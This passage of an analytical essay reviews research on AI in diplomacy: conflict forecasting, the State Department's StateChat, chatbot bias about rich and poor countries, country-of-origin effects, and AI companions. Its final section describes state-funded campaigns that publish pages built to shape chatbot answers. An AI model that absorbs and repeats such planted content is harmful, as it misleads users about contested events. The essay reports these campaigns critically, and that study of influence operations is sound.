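A model can score high on accuracy despite such failures. The European Commission's similar index forecasts conflict in 191 countries one to four years ahead, with accuracy and precision above 98%, according to Slunkin. But if new wars broke out in four of 200 countries in a given year, a model that always predicted peace would be right 98% of the time and still be useless. Precision, the share of predicted conflicts that occur, can be high because many of the predictions are for wars already under way. A ministry needs to know how often the model predicted violence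 in countries that had been peaceful, and whether an experienced desk officer would have done better.

The desk officer also learns from the past. In *Beyond Borders*, Blaser, a former US diplomat, calls diplomacy "a profession shaped by precedent", in which people read old cables and study past communiqués. Manor's own work relies on the past too. His doctoral thesis looked for moments to mediate in tweets from two 2014 crises, and the 2026 article forecasts how ministries will use AI from how they used Twitter. The article's forecasts may still be good, for the same reason that PREVIEW's may be.

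The uncertainty paradox is a more serious problem for PREVIEW. A conflict dataset that relies on news reports will miss violence in places with few reporters, so those countries will look safer than they are. A ranked list then makes the error hard to see. The country in eleventh place may get no money even though its score is almost the same as the tenth's. The article rightly treats an institution's excessive faith in AI as a form of bias separate from flaws in the data or the model.

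A biased model may still leave a ministry no more uncertain than before, because diplomats are biased too and may be wrong more often. The greater danger is overconfidence. Di Martino and Ford argue in *Navigating uncertainty* that AI applications hide uncertainty by giving one answer, in an authoritative tone, when several are possible. This is truer of chatbots than of dashboards that show probabilities. A ministry can check those probabilities by seeing whether violence later occurs in about 30% of the countries given a 30% risk.

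### From social media to agents

Much of the 2026 article's evidence comes from social media, but AI differs from social media in ways that affect the comparison. BIDD's *Digital Diplomacy in an Asocial World* calls AI "asocial" because its users talk to software rather than to a community. A ministry that feared Twitter because strangers might mock its posts does not have that reason to fear an internal drafting tool. The tool's risks are leaks and unnoticed errors, and a ministry may be relaxed about them because nobody outside can see them.

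AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, weaken the De-evolution scenario in particular. In *Diplomacy in the Age of AI Agents*, Pérez-Hernández, a diplomat who has built simulated embassies, describes agents that follow six committees at once, note which delegations changed their wording and deliver a briefing at 7 a.m. He estimates that three diplomats with good agents could do work that used to require fifteen, though the figure doesn't come from a trial. If he is even partly right, data collection will be one of the first tasks diplomats lose.

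Diplomats would still gather the information that AI agents cannot reach, such as what an official says over dinner. They have always done this, and the 1961 Vienna Convention lists reporting on the host country among an embassy's functions, so doing more of it would hardly be a step backwards. Pérez-Hernández also suggests using agents to rehearse how other delegations might react to a proposal. He does not treat the rehearsal as a prediction, which makes it less vulnerable to the temporal paradox.

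Government policy matters as much as it did in the social media era, and may matter even more. According to *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026), the department sent an internal cable in October 2026 telling American diplomats to use President Trump's preferred term in emails, speeches, websites and official titles. Manor's 2026 article predicts that metaphors will reach ministries through the media, but the State Department imposed this one directly.

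Politics also determined which model the diplomats could use. After the president ordered an end to contracts with Anthropic, the department removed Claude models from StateChat, its internal chatbot, and switched to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. According to Briefly's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat*, the chatbot's data now ended in May 2024 instead of June 2025. Twitter's owners could change the rules for a ministry's public posts, but a change of AI supplier alters the tool its staff use to read and write. Sevin and Eken's warning about dependence on technology companies looks stronger now than it did in 2024, although in this case the government made the change.

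### What ministries actually do with AI

The 2026 article claims that few ministries use AI in sophisticated ways. Simple use is common. The US State Department's StateChat had more than 62,000 users and reached 98% of American diplomatic posts by June 2026, according to MeriTalk's *State Dept Releases GenAI Playbook* (2026). Diplomats use it largely for research and drafting. The department produced an average of 6,300 cables a day in 2023.

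The article predicted that governments which treat AI as a security matter, including the American one, might adopt it more slowly and for simpler tasks. American diplomats in fact adopted it quickly, though so far mostly for simple tasks. In Bjola and Manor's terms, the change is wide but still fairly shallow.

The reported savings call for some caution. *How the State Department Is Putting Generative AI to Work*, published by the Technology Modernization Fund, the federal fund that paid for the project, gives an average saving of two hours a week per user and projects a total saving of nearly two million hours in 2026. Spread over 62,000 people, that total is less than 40 minutes a week each, so the two-hour figure probably applies to a smaller group of keen users.

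The State Department's use of AI agents was still mostly a plan in the spring of 2026. FedScoop's *State Department eyes agentic AI for taking on ‘high-volume workflows’* (2026) reports that Amy Ritualo, the department's acting chief data and AI officer, said in April that it was "at an exploration stage". One idea was for agents to handle the paperwork when diplomats move to a new post, which involves dozens of computer systems as well as arrangements for children's schooling and pets. Agents might also help test policies, but Ritualo ruled out letting them make foreign policy decisions.

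Some diplomats had gone further with AI than their department's plans. In *Leading Edge*, Kruchoski, a former State Department official, describes an officer who used three AI systems to analyse reactions to a major speech, pull together cables and draft recommendations, finishing several days' work in an afternoon. At a six-hour event, ten teams of diplomats each built a working tool, and some of these were chatbots for negotiation training. Kruchoski says such tools are not for high-stakes use. He also warns that staff turn to commercial tools on their own devices when official ones are slow to arrive, so staff at a cautious ministry may be using more AI than the ministry knows about.

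Other countries show the same mixture. In Britain, a language model drafts replies to routine consular emails, and officers approve or edit them. In 2024, Ukraine introduced an AI-generated spokesperson for consular announcements. Croatia's more ambitious "Bilateral Navigator", which Blaser describes, profiles relations between more than 18,500 pairs of countries. A Washington think tank has built a system that drafts alternative ceasefire clauses from old peace treaties, and Slunkin reports that Ukrainian officials tested it in late 2024.

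The claim that few ministries use AI in sophisticated ways is therefore still roughly right for generative AI, at least judging by what ministries disclose. It is less accurate for AI in general, since conflict-forecasting tools like PREVIEW predate ChatGPT. It may also soon be outdated. MeriTalk reports that the State Department's strategy already includes AI agents for crisis response and oversight of foreign aid.

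Whether De-evolution or Augmentation is more likely depends on what diplomats do with the time they save, which usage figures don't measure. The Technology Modernization Fund says staff now spend more time on analysis and relationships, but gives no measurements. Kruchoski takes seriously the common complaint that in a bureaucracy, time saved on one cable goes into writing another report.

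## How AI systems describe countries and influence their users

Years before he wrote about AI, Manor wrote about states that blur the real and the false. *On Post-Reality Digital Diplomacy* (Manor, 2017) argues that foreign ministries once used social media mainly to dispute what events meant. During the 2014 war in Gaza, for example, Israel's ministry did not deny that air strikes had killed Palestinian civilians, but said that Hamas had used many of them as human shields. In the Crimean crisis of the same year, ministries began to dispute whether events had happened. Russia's ministry repeatedly denied that its troops had entered eastern Ukraine, even after the United States released satellite images. Manor called this "post-reality" and asked how the UN Security Council could debate the Syrian crisis if its members could not agree that the crisis existed.

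Some of his examples fit the idea poorly. In late 2016 the Russian ministry showed people in Aleppo celebrating Christmas, while the British ministry showed a city in ruins. Both could be true, since some residents could celebrate even with much of the city destroyed.

Generative AI led Manor to redefine "post-reality". *Public Diplomacy in the Era of Post-Reality* (Manor, 2024) uses "post-truth" for several accounts of the same event and "post-reality" for convincing evidence of events that never took place. The Crimean crisis, his main example of post-reality in 2017, now illustrates post-truth, because everyone agreed that armed men had appeared in Crimea and disagreed only about who they were. An example of post-reality would be a claim that there were no armed men in Crimea, supported by fake photographs of daily life and forged CIA satellite images. The newer definition is more useful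 because it identifies what AI changes. Ministries used to prove their claims with images, videos and documents, all of which are now easy to fake. Manor's examples of these "real fakes" in the announcement of a Geneva Graduate Institute webinar, *AI and the End of Diplomacy?*, include minutes of diplomatic meetings that never happened.

As a remedy, Manor proposes that ministries form long-term alliances with people the public already trusts. Ukraine recruited the actor Mark Hamill, the singer Barbra Streisand and the historian Timothy Snyder, who have very different followers. But a forger can impersonate Hamill as easily as fake a satellite image, so these alliances work only if followers know which account to check.

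### How chatbots describe rich and poor countries

Most of Manor's empirical research on AI examines chatbots' ordinary answers, which can mislead people even when nobody has forged anything. In an early study, *Analyzing AI Bias*, Samuel-Azran, Manor and colleagues (2024) talked with chatbots on character.ai, a platform of AI characters, about terrorism and sport before the Paris Olympics. The chatbots described Islam as more violent than other religions and Muslims as the people most likely to attack the Games. The researchers found this bias to be more unanimous and more authoritative in tone than bias in traditional or social media. The study is now mainly of historical interest, since newer models have replaced those of 2024. Users also design many of the platform's characters, so a reply may reflect the character as much as the model.

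The preprint *Perpetuating Disparities in Nation Brands* examines how ChatGPT described 24 countries of the Global North and South. It is almost certainly the study that Manor cites elsewhere as "Manor and Segev 2025", since the subject and findings match. Quantitative and qualitative analysis both found a consistent gap. ChatGPT described northern countries as affluent, rich in cultural heritage and attractive to immigrants, and southern countries in terms of scarcity, inequality, crime and corruption. Summarizing the work with Segev, Manor writes that ChatGPT also gave southern countries little credit for contributing to world history and culture.

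The preprint treats this as a challenge to a recent theory of nation branding, in which states and their stakeholders create a country's image together. Chatbots now contribute to that image too, and they draw on whatever is readily available online, including stereotypes.

Other researchers found a milder gap. *ChatGPT Exhibits Bias Toward Developed Countries Over Developing Ones* (2025) compared the ten countries that score highest on the Human Development Index, which combines income, schooling and life expectancy, with the ten that score lowest. ChatGPT's descriptions were generally positive about all 20, but more positive about the ten most developed.

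The largest of these studies is *The silicon gaze* (2026), by Kerche, Zook and Graham of the Oxford Internet Institute and the University of Kentucky. Between March and May 2025, they sent 20.3 million queries to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Each query named two places and made the model choose one, as in "Which country is safer, Germany or Brazil?" The queries covered 197 countries, along with some states, cities and neighbourhoods, and used 311 kinds of comparison, such as which place has better bread or smarter people.

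They asked about every pair twice, once in each order, because the model sometimes picked whichever country came first. A country gained a point if the model chose it both times, lost a point if the model chose the other country both times, and kept the same score if the answers conflicted. Ranking all the countries on one question therefore took 38,612 queries, and scores could range from −196 to 196.

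In a summary for the institute, Kerche and Graham (2026), in *New study finds that ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities*, report that the model systematically favoured wealthier, Western regions. On "smarter" people, all the high-income countries ranked near the top and most African countries near the bottom, with Chad last. The full paper also contains exceptions, such as Nigeria's high rank for music. It sorts the results into five overlapping kinds of bias:

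| Bias | How it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Text that is easy to collect, much of it in English, dominates the training data | Sub-Saharan Africa ranks low for bread despite its own baking traditions |
| Pattern | The model repeats associations that are common in its data | Rich countries rank as "smarter" |
| Averaging | Many sources shrink to one familiar idea | Iran ranks first for poetry |
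| Trope | Mild stereotypes get past safety training | North Korea ranks as the "stingiest" country |
| Proxy | Countable things stand in for vague qualities | The United States and Israel rank high for "entrepreneurial spirit", which may reflect venture capital |

The researchers inferred these causes from the rankings because OpenAI does not let outsiders inspect the model. Their method also makes ChatGPT seem blunter than it is with ordinary users. When they asked the regular ChatGPT website for the best country in the world, it gave a long answer with several criteria. The forced choices still reveal associations that may not be visible in a polite answer, but they do not measure how often users encounter them.

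### When is an unequal description biased?

Some of the rankings may be reasonable. Persian poetry is deservedly famous, and a model that ranks Iran first is not obviously wrong. Kerche and colleagues warn against calling the rankings correct or incorrect, and did not compare them with outside measures. The study based on the Human Development Index has a similar problem, because an accurate description of the ten lowest-scoring countries would mention more hardship than a description of the ten highest-scoring countries.

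Bias is easiest to establish when a question has a factual answer. Kerche and colleagues cite WorldBench, a 2024 project that found language models less accurate about poorer countries, especially those in sub-Saharan Africa. Real differences between countries cannot explain why a model makes more mistakes about some of them. For questions with no factual answer, such as which country has "smellier" people, any consistent ranking is a prejudice.

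The hardest cases are descriptions in which every sentence is true. In his April 2025 post on AI in public diplomacy, Manor complained that chatbots call Global South countries violent and corrupt but leave out violence in the United States and corruption in France and Britain. An accurate description of Nigeria that dwells on corruption can still mislead if the chatbot mentions only museums and food when asked the same question about France.

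Researchers could test for bias by asking a chatbot the same question about every country and comparing how often it mentions a problem with how common that problem is. The United States has a much higher homicide rate than Indonesia, so a chatbot that mentioned violence only for Indonesia would be biased, but one that mentioned corruption more often for Nigeria than for France might not be. By this standard, the finding about culture is some of the best evidence in Manor's work that chatbots are biased. Poverty doesn't justify giving the Global South a minor part in world history, since writing began in what are now Iraq and Egypt.

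### One question to three chatbots

Marketing researchers use the term "country-of-origin effect" for the way a label such as "Made in Germany" changes what buyers think of a product. In *AI's Country-of-Origin Effect* (September 2025), Manor looked for a similar effect in AI by asking three chatbots from different countries why America supports Ukraine in the war with Russia.

ChatGPT, from the United States, gave five reasons for American support of Ukraine: Russia's challenge to the post-war order, its threat to NATO, the need to reassure allies, profits for American arms and oil companies, and rivalry with Russia and China. Mistral, from France, gave many of the same reasons but said more about NATO and Europe. It called the invasion "brutal" and said American aid was defending democracy and stability. DeepSeek, from China, said that the United States leads the international order and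 could weaken a rival without "risking a single American soldier". It also mentioned Russian "energy blackmail" and war crimes. BIDD's *How Different AIs Frame America’s Support for Ukraine*, a repost of Manor's longer account, quotes DeepSeek's references to the massacre in Bucha and the abduction of children. Neither of the other chatbots mentioned atrocities.

Manor concluded that each answer reflected the outlook of the chatbot's home country, and that AI systems are "an extension of state power". DeepSeek's answer does not fit this conclusion well, because it condemned Russian war crimes and Chinese foreign policy does not. Manor suggests that Russia is a potential rival of China as well as an ally, but by that reasoning both praise for Russia and criticism of it would have supported his conclusion. ChatGPT's remark that American companies profit from the war does not sound much like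 state messaging either. Manor also draws neater contrasts in his later writing, where he attributes the theme of defending democracy to American systems, although in this test it came from Mistral.

The test shows that three answers to one question differed on one occasion. A diplomat can use such a test to learn in a few minutes which points a chatbot raises or leaves out. The test does not show why the answers differed. Chatbots often answer the same question differently on a second try, so Manor would have to ask each one many times to learn whether ChatGPT's answers differ more from DeepSeek's than from one another. He would also need to test several systems from each country to separate the effect of the country from that of the company. Ideally, the people judging the answers would not know which system had written them.

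Manor's earlier test on American support for Israel's war in Gaza, reposted as BIDD's *AI's Country of Origin Effect*, included two American chatbots, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, which gave different answers. Copilot called Hamas "militants". ChatGPT repeatedly described how American and Israeli officials "frame" the war, and added that American media coverage helps justify unconditional support for Israel.

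The user's location may also affect how ChatGPT describes a country. According to Ynet's *Ask ChatGPT about Israel*, the Israeli company Whitebox sent ChatGPT identical prompts from Israel, the United States, Turkey and Spain, and found that it framed Israel differently in each country. Whitebox tracks how brands and countries appear in AI answers, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

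A much larger test found only a partial home bias. In *Do language models favor their home countries?*, Chang, Weener, Chen and colleagues (2025) had four models rate world leaders and countries on a five-point scale over three days in March 2025, collecting between 1,200 and 10,000 responses from each model. DeepSeek rated China's leader, Xi Jinping, higher than the other models did, but it rated France's president, Emmanuel Macron, higher still, and it rated Taiwan and Japan highest among countries. Mistral, a French model, rated Macron no higher than the other models did. The two American models, from OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, rated Donald Trump negatively while he was president.

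DeepSeek rated Xi and China more favourably in Chinese than in English, and OpenAI's model showed a broadly similar pattern. This suggests that some of what looks like a Chinese point of view comes from Chinese-language text rather than the developer's country. The researchers also found a sign of deliberate restrictions when they asked DeepSeek to rate Xi, as its visible reasoning included a note to avoid commenting on his domestic policies.

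These results do not refute Manor, because rating leaders is different from explaining a war. A model could rate Macron highly and still explain events from a Chinese perspective. But the results do make it unsafe to assume that a chatbot takes its government's side.

### A gauge of world opinion?

Manor has also suggested that ministries could use chatbots to gauge global public opinion. Companies train chatbots on websites, social media posts, blogs and comments, so in his view a chatbot's list of ten good things about France would summarise common beliefs about the country. A ministry could use such answers to learn about its country's reputation and plan campaigns. African governments, for example, could use them to identify misconceptions to correct.

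Manor concedes that nobody designed chatbots for this purpose, that they learn mostly from English text and that they reproduce stereotypes. He therefore proposes them only as "an initial data set". Even this may overrate them, because a survey samples people, while a chatbot learns from whoever writes online, which gives prolific writers more weight and leaves out people who post nothing. Developers also train models to avoid offensive answers, so a widespread prejudice could be missing from those answers. Kerche and colleagues suspect that this training is why their model refused or gave conflicting answers most often when asked insulting questions about people's looks or intelligence.

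The proposal is also hard to reconcile with the country-of-origin effect. If American and Chinese chatbots promote their own countries' views, neither is a good gauge of world opinion. Manor could reply that each summarises a different body of text, but a ministry would then need to know whose opinions each one contains.

Surveys are also much better than chatbot answers at showing changes in public opinion. Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026) cites a Pew survey in which 60% of Americans had an unfavourable view of Israel, up from 53% a year earlier. If a chatbot's answers about Israel became more negative over the same year, the cause might be public opinion, a new model or a change in how it searches the web. The answers still reliably show what people are told when they ask a chatbot about a country, which ministries have good reason to monitor.

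### AI companions

Manor expects chatbots to have more influence when users are attached to them. He uses the term "synthetic intimacy" for the closeness people can feel towards an AI companion, such as a chatbot friend or therapist. *AI Companions* (Manor, 2025) argues that people who trust a companion with their fears and marital problems will also start asking it about world events. A state could exploit this. For example, a Russian-made companion might offer emotional support and repeat the Kremlin's version of events when the user asks about Ukraine.

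Manor develops the idea in *AI Companions and the Threat of Weaponized Synthetic Intimacy*, published by E-International Relations. A foreign government's operation to influence people through AI companions would be cheap, because its designers could build on an existing model like ChatGPT. It would also be hard to counter, because journalists can see and respond to propaganda on social media but cannot see private conversations. A user whose companion helped them through a divorce may also refuse to believe that it is working for a foreign government.

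Manor proposes action in four areas:

- **Prevention:** regulators would vet and test companion apps, and app stores would remove malicious ones.
- **Detection:** users would report their concerns, and governments would look for sudden changes in how companions behave across a whole system.
- **Response:** governments would publish detailed evidence that a state was manipulating a companion.
- **Resilience:** public programmes would teach heavy users how AI works.

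Testing is the most promising of these, because investigators can pose as users without reading anyone's private messages. User reports look weaker, since by Manor's argument the people most attached to a companion are the least likely to suspect it. Looking for system-wide changes would require data from the companies, and governments would have to show that they were not reading citizens' most personal conversations. A propagandist who builds on ChatGPT also risks having OpenAI cut off access.

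There is better evidence that people become attached to AI companions than that companions are used for political manipulation. Manor cites a report in *The Economist* that 42% of American high school students had used AI as a "friend" in the past year. Studies disagree about whether companions reduce loneliness or are associated with more of it. Manor wrote in December 2025 that the use of companions by states to spread disinformation "has yet to take form".

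Chatbots can change people's beliefs without intimacy. Chang and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which talking with a chatbot durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories by up to 20%. They noted in 2025 that existing research had not directly measured whether talking with a chatbot makes people believe more misinformation. Manor's argument also depends on a trusted companion persuading people better than an ordinary chatbot making the same case. An experiment could test this by having both deliver the same political message, ideally a harmless one.

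### Images that nobody has to believe

In *Public Diplomacy in an Age of Synthetic Intertextuality* (May 2026), Manor describes a kind of AI image that can influence people without deceiving them. He starts from the critic Roland Barthes's idea that every text refers to earlier ones, and applies it to the AI images people now use to comment on the news. After the United States captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, one such image showed him frozen like Han Solo in *Star Wars*, with Trump as the gangster Jabba the Hutt. Nobody would mistake it for a photograph, but viewers need to know the films to understand it.

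Manor expects pop-culture images of war to have four effects. They make wars look simple and easy to win, which creates unrealistic expectations of diplomacy. They spread because people enjoy recognising the references, and diplomats who miss those references cannot follow the debate. Leaders take on the appeal of the characters they resemble, so "Darth Putin" may inspire awe as well as dislike. Groups that picture each other as orcs will find it harder to cooperate.

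Manor's worry about simplification continues his criticism of Ukraine's memes, which did not need AI. AI now lets anyone make such an image with a short prompt. Manor says this has made pop culture references a "dominant communicative logic", but he gives examples without measuring how common they are. His own example is also less simple than his theory suggests, since he gives three readings of the Maduro image: that Maduro is Trump's favourite decoration, that Trump is a gangster, and that Trump has terrible taste.

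### How states try to change the answers

In the country-of-origin post, Manor advised diplomats to check how chatbots portray their country and to counter negative portrayals with digital branding campaigns. Israel is already paying for something similar. In September 2025 it hired a firm run by Brad Parscale, who managed Trump's 2020 campaign. Axios reports that Israel has paid the firm $9 million for work that also includes social media.

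Chatbots draw on web searches as well as their training data, so a campaign can try to influence them by publishing pages they are likely to find. Parscale's team created nine websites for this purpose and tested them on a simulated AI platform. The team found that the platform favoured pages with solid sources, a factual tone and a clear structure. It says popular chatbots now use the material but has released no data. When Axios asked ChatGPT about Israel and Hamas in language from one of the sites, the answer cited none of the nine. One search is too little to show that the campaign failed, and Manor's test, which relied on one question, has the same limitation.

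A second campaign relies more on volume. 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* describes the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, which published more than 100 unsigned articles in less than a month. Many of the headlines are questions a person might ask a chatbot, such as "Why Is Israel Seen as the Aggressor?" An AI-detection tool classified the text of three articles as entirely machine-written, apart from the bibliographies. The site also has a file that helps language models read its content. The American marketing firm that runs the site sells a service called "AI Story Optimization", and its filings with the US government include invoices for $900,000 and $100,000.

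These campaigns are unusually well documented, partly because American law requires firms working for foreign governments to register. Other states may reach chatbots through their own news outlets. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, warns in *AI Amplified Narratives* (2026) that content from Qatari, Russian, Turkish and Chinese state media flows freely into AI systems. It wants AI companies to give such outlets less weight.

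If these methods work, they will favour governments that can pay for them, and many of the countries ChatGPT describes worst cannot spend millions of dollars to influence its answers. The methods would also make chatbots a less reliable gauge of opinion, since a ministry that used one to check its country's reputation might get answers shaped by its own campaign.
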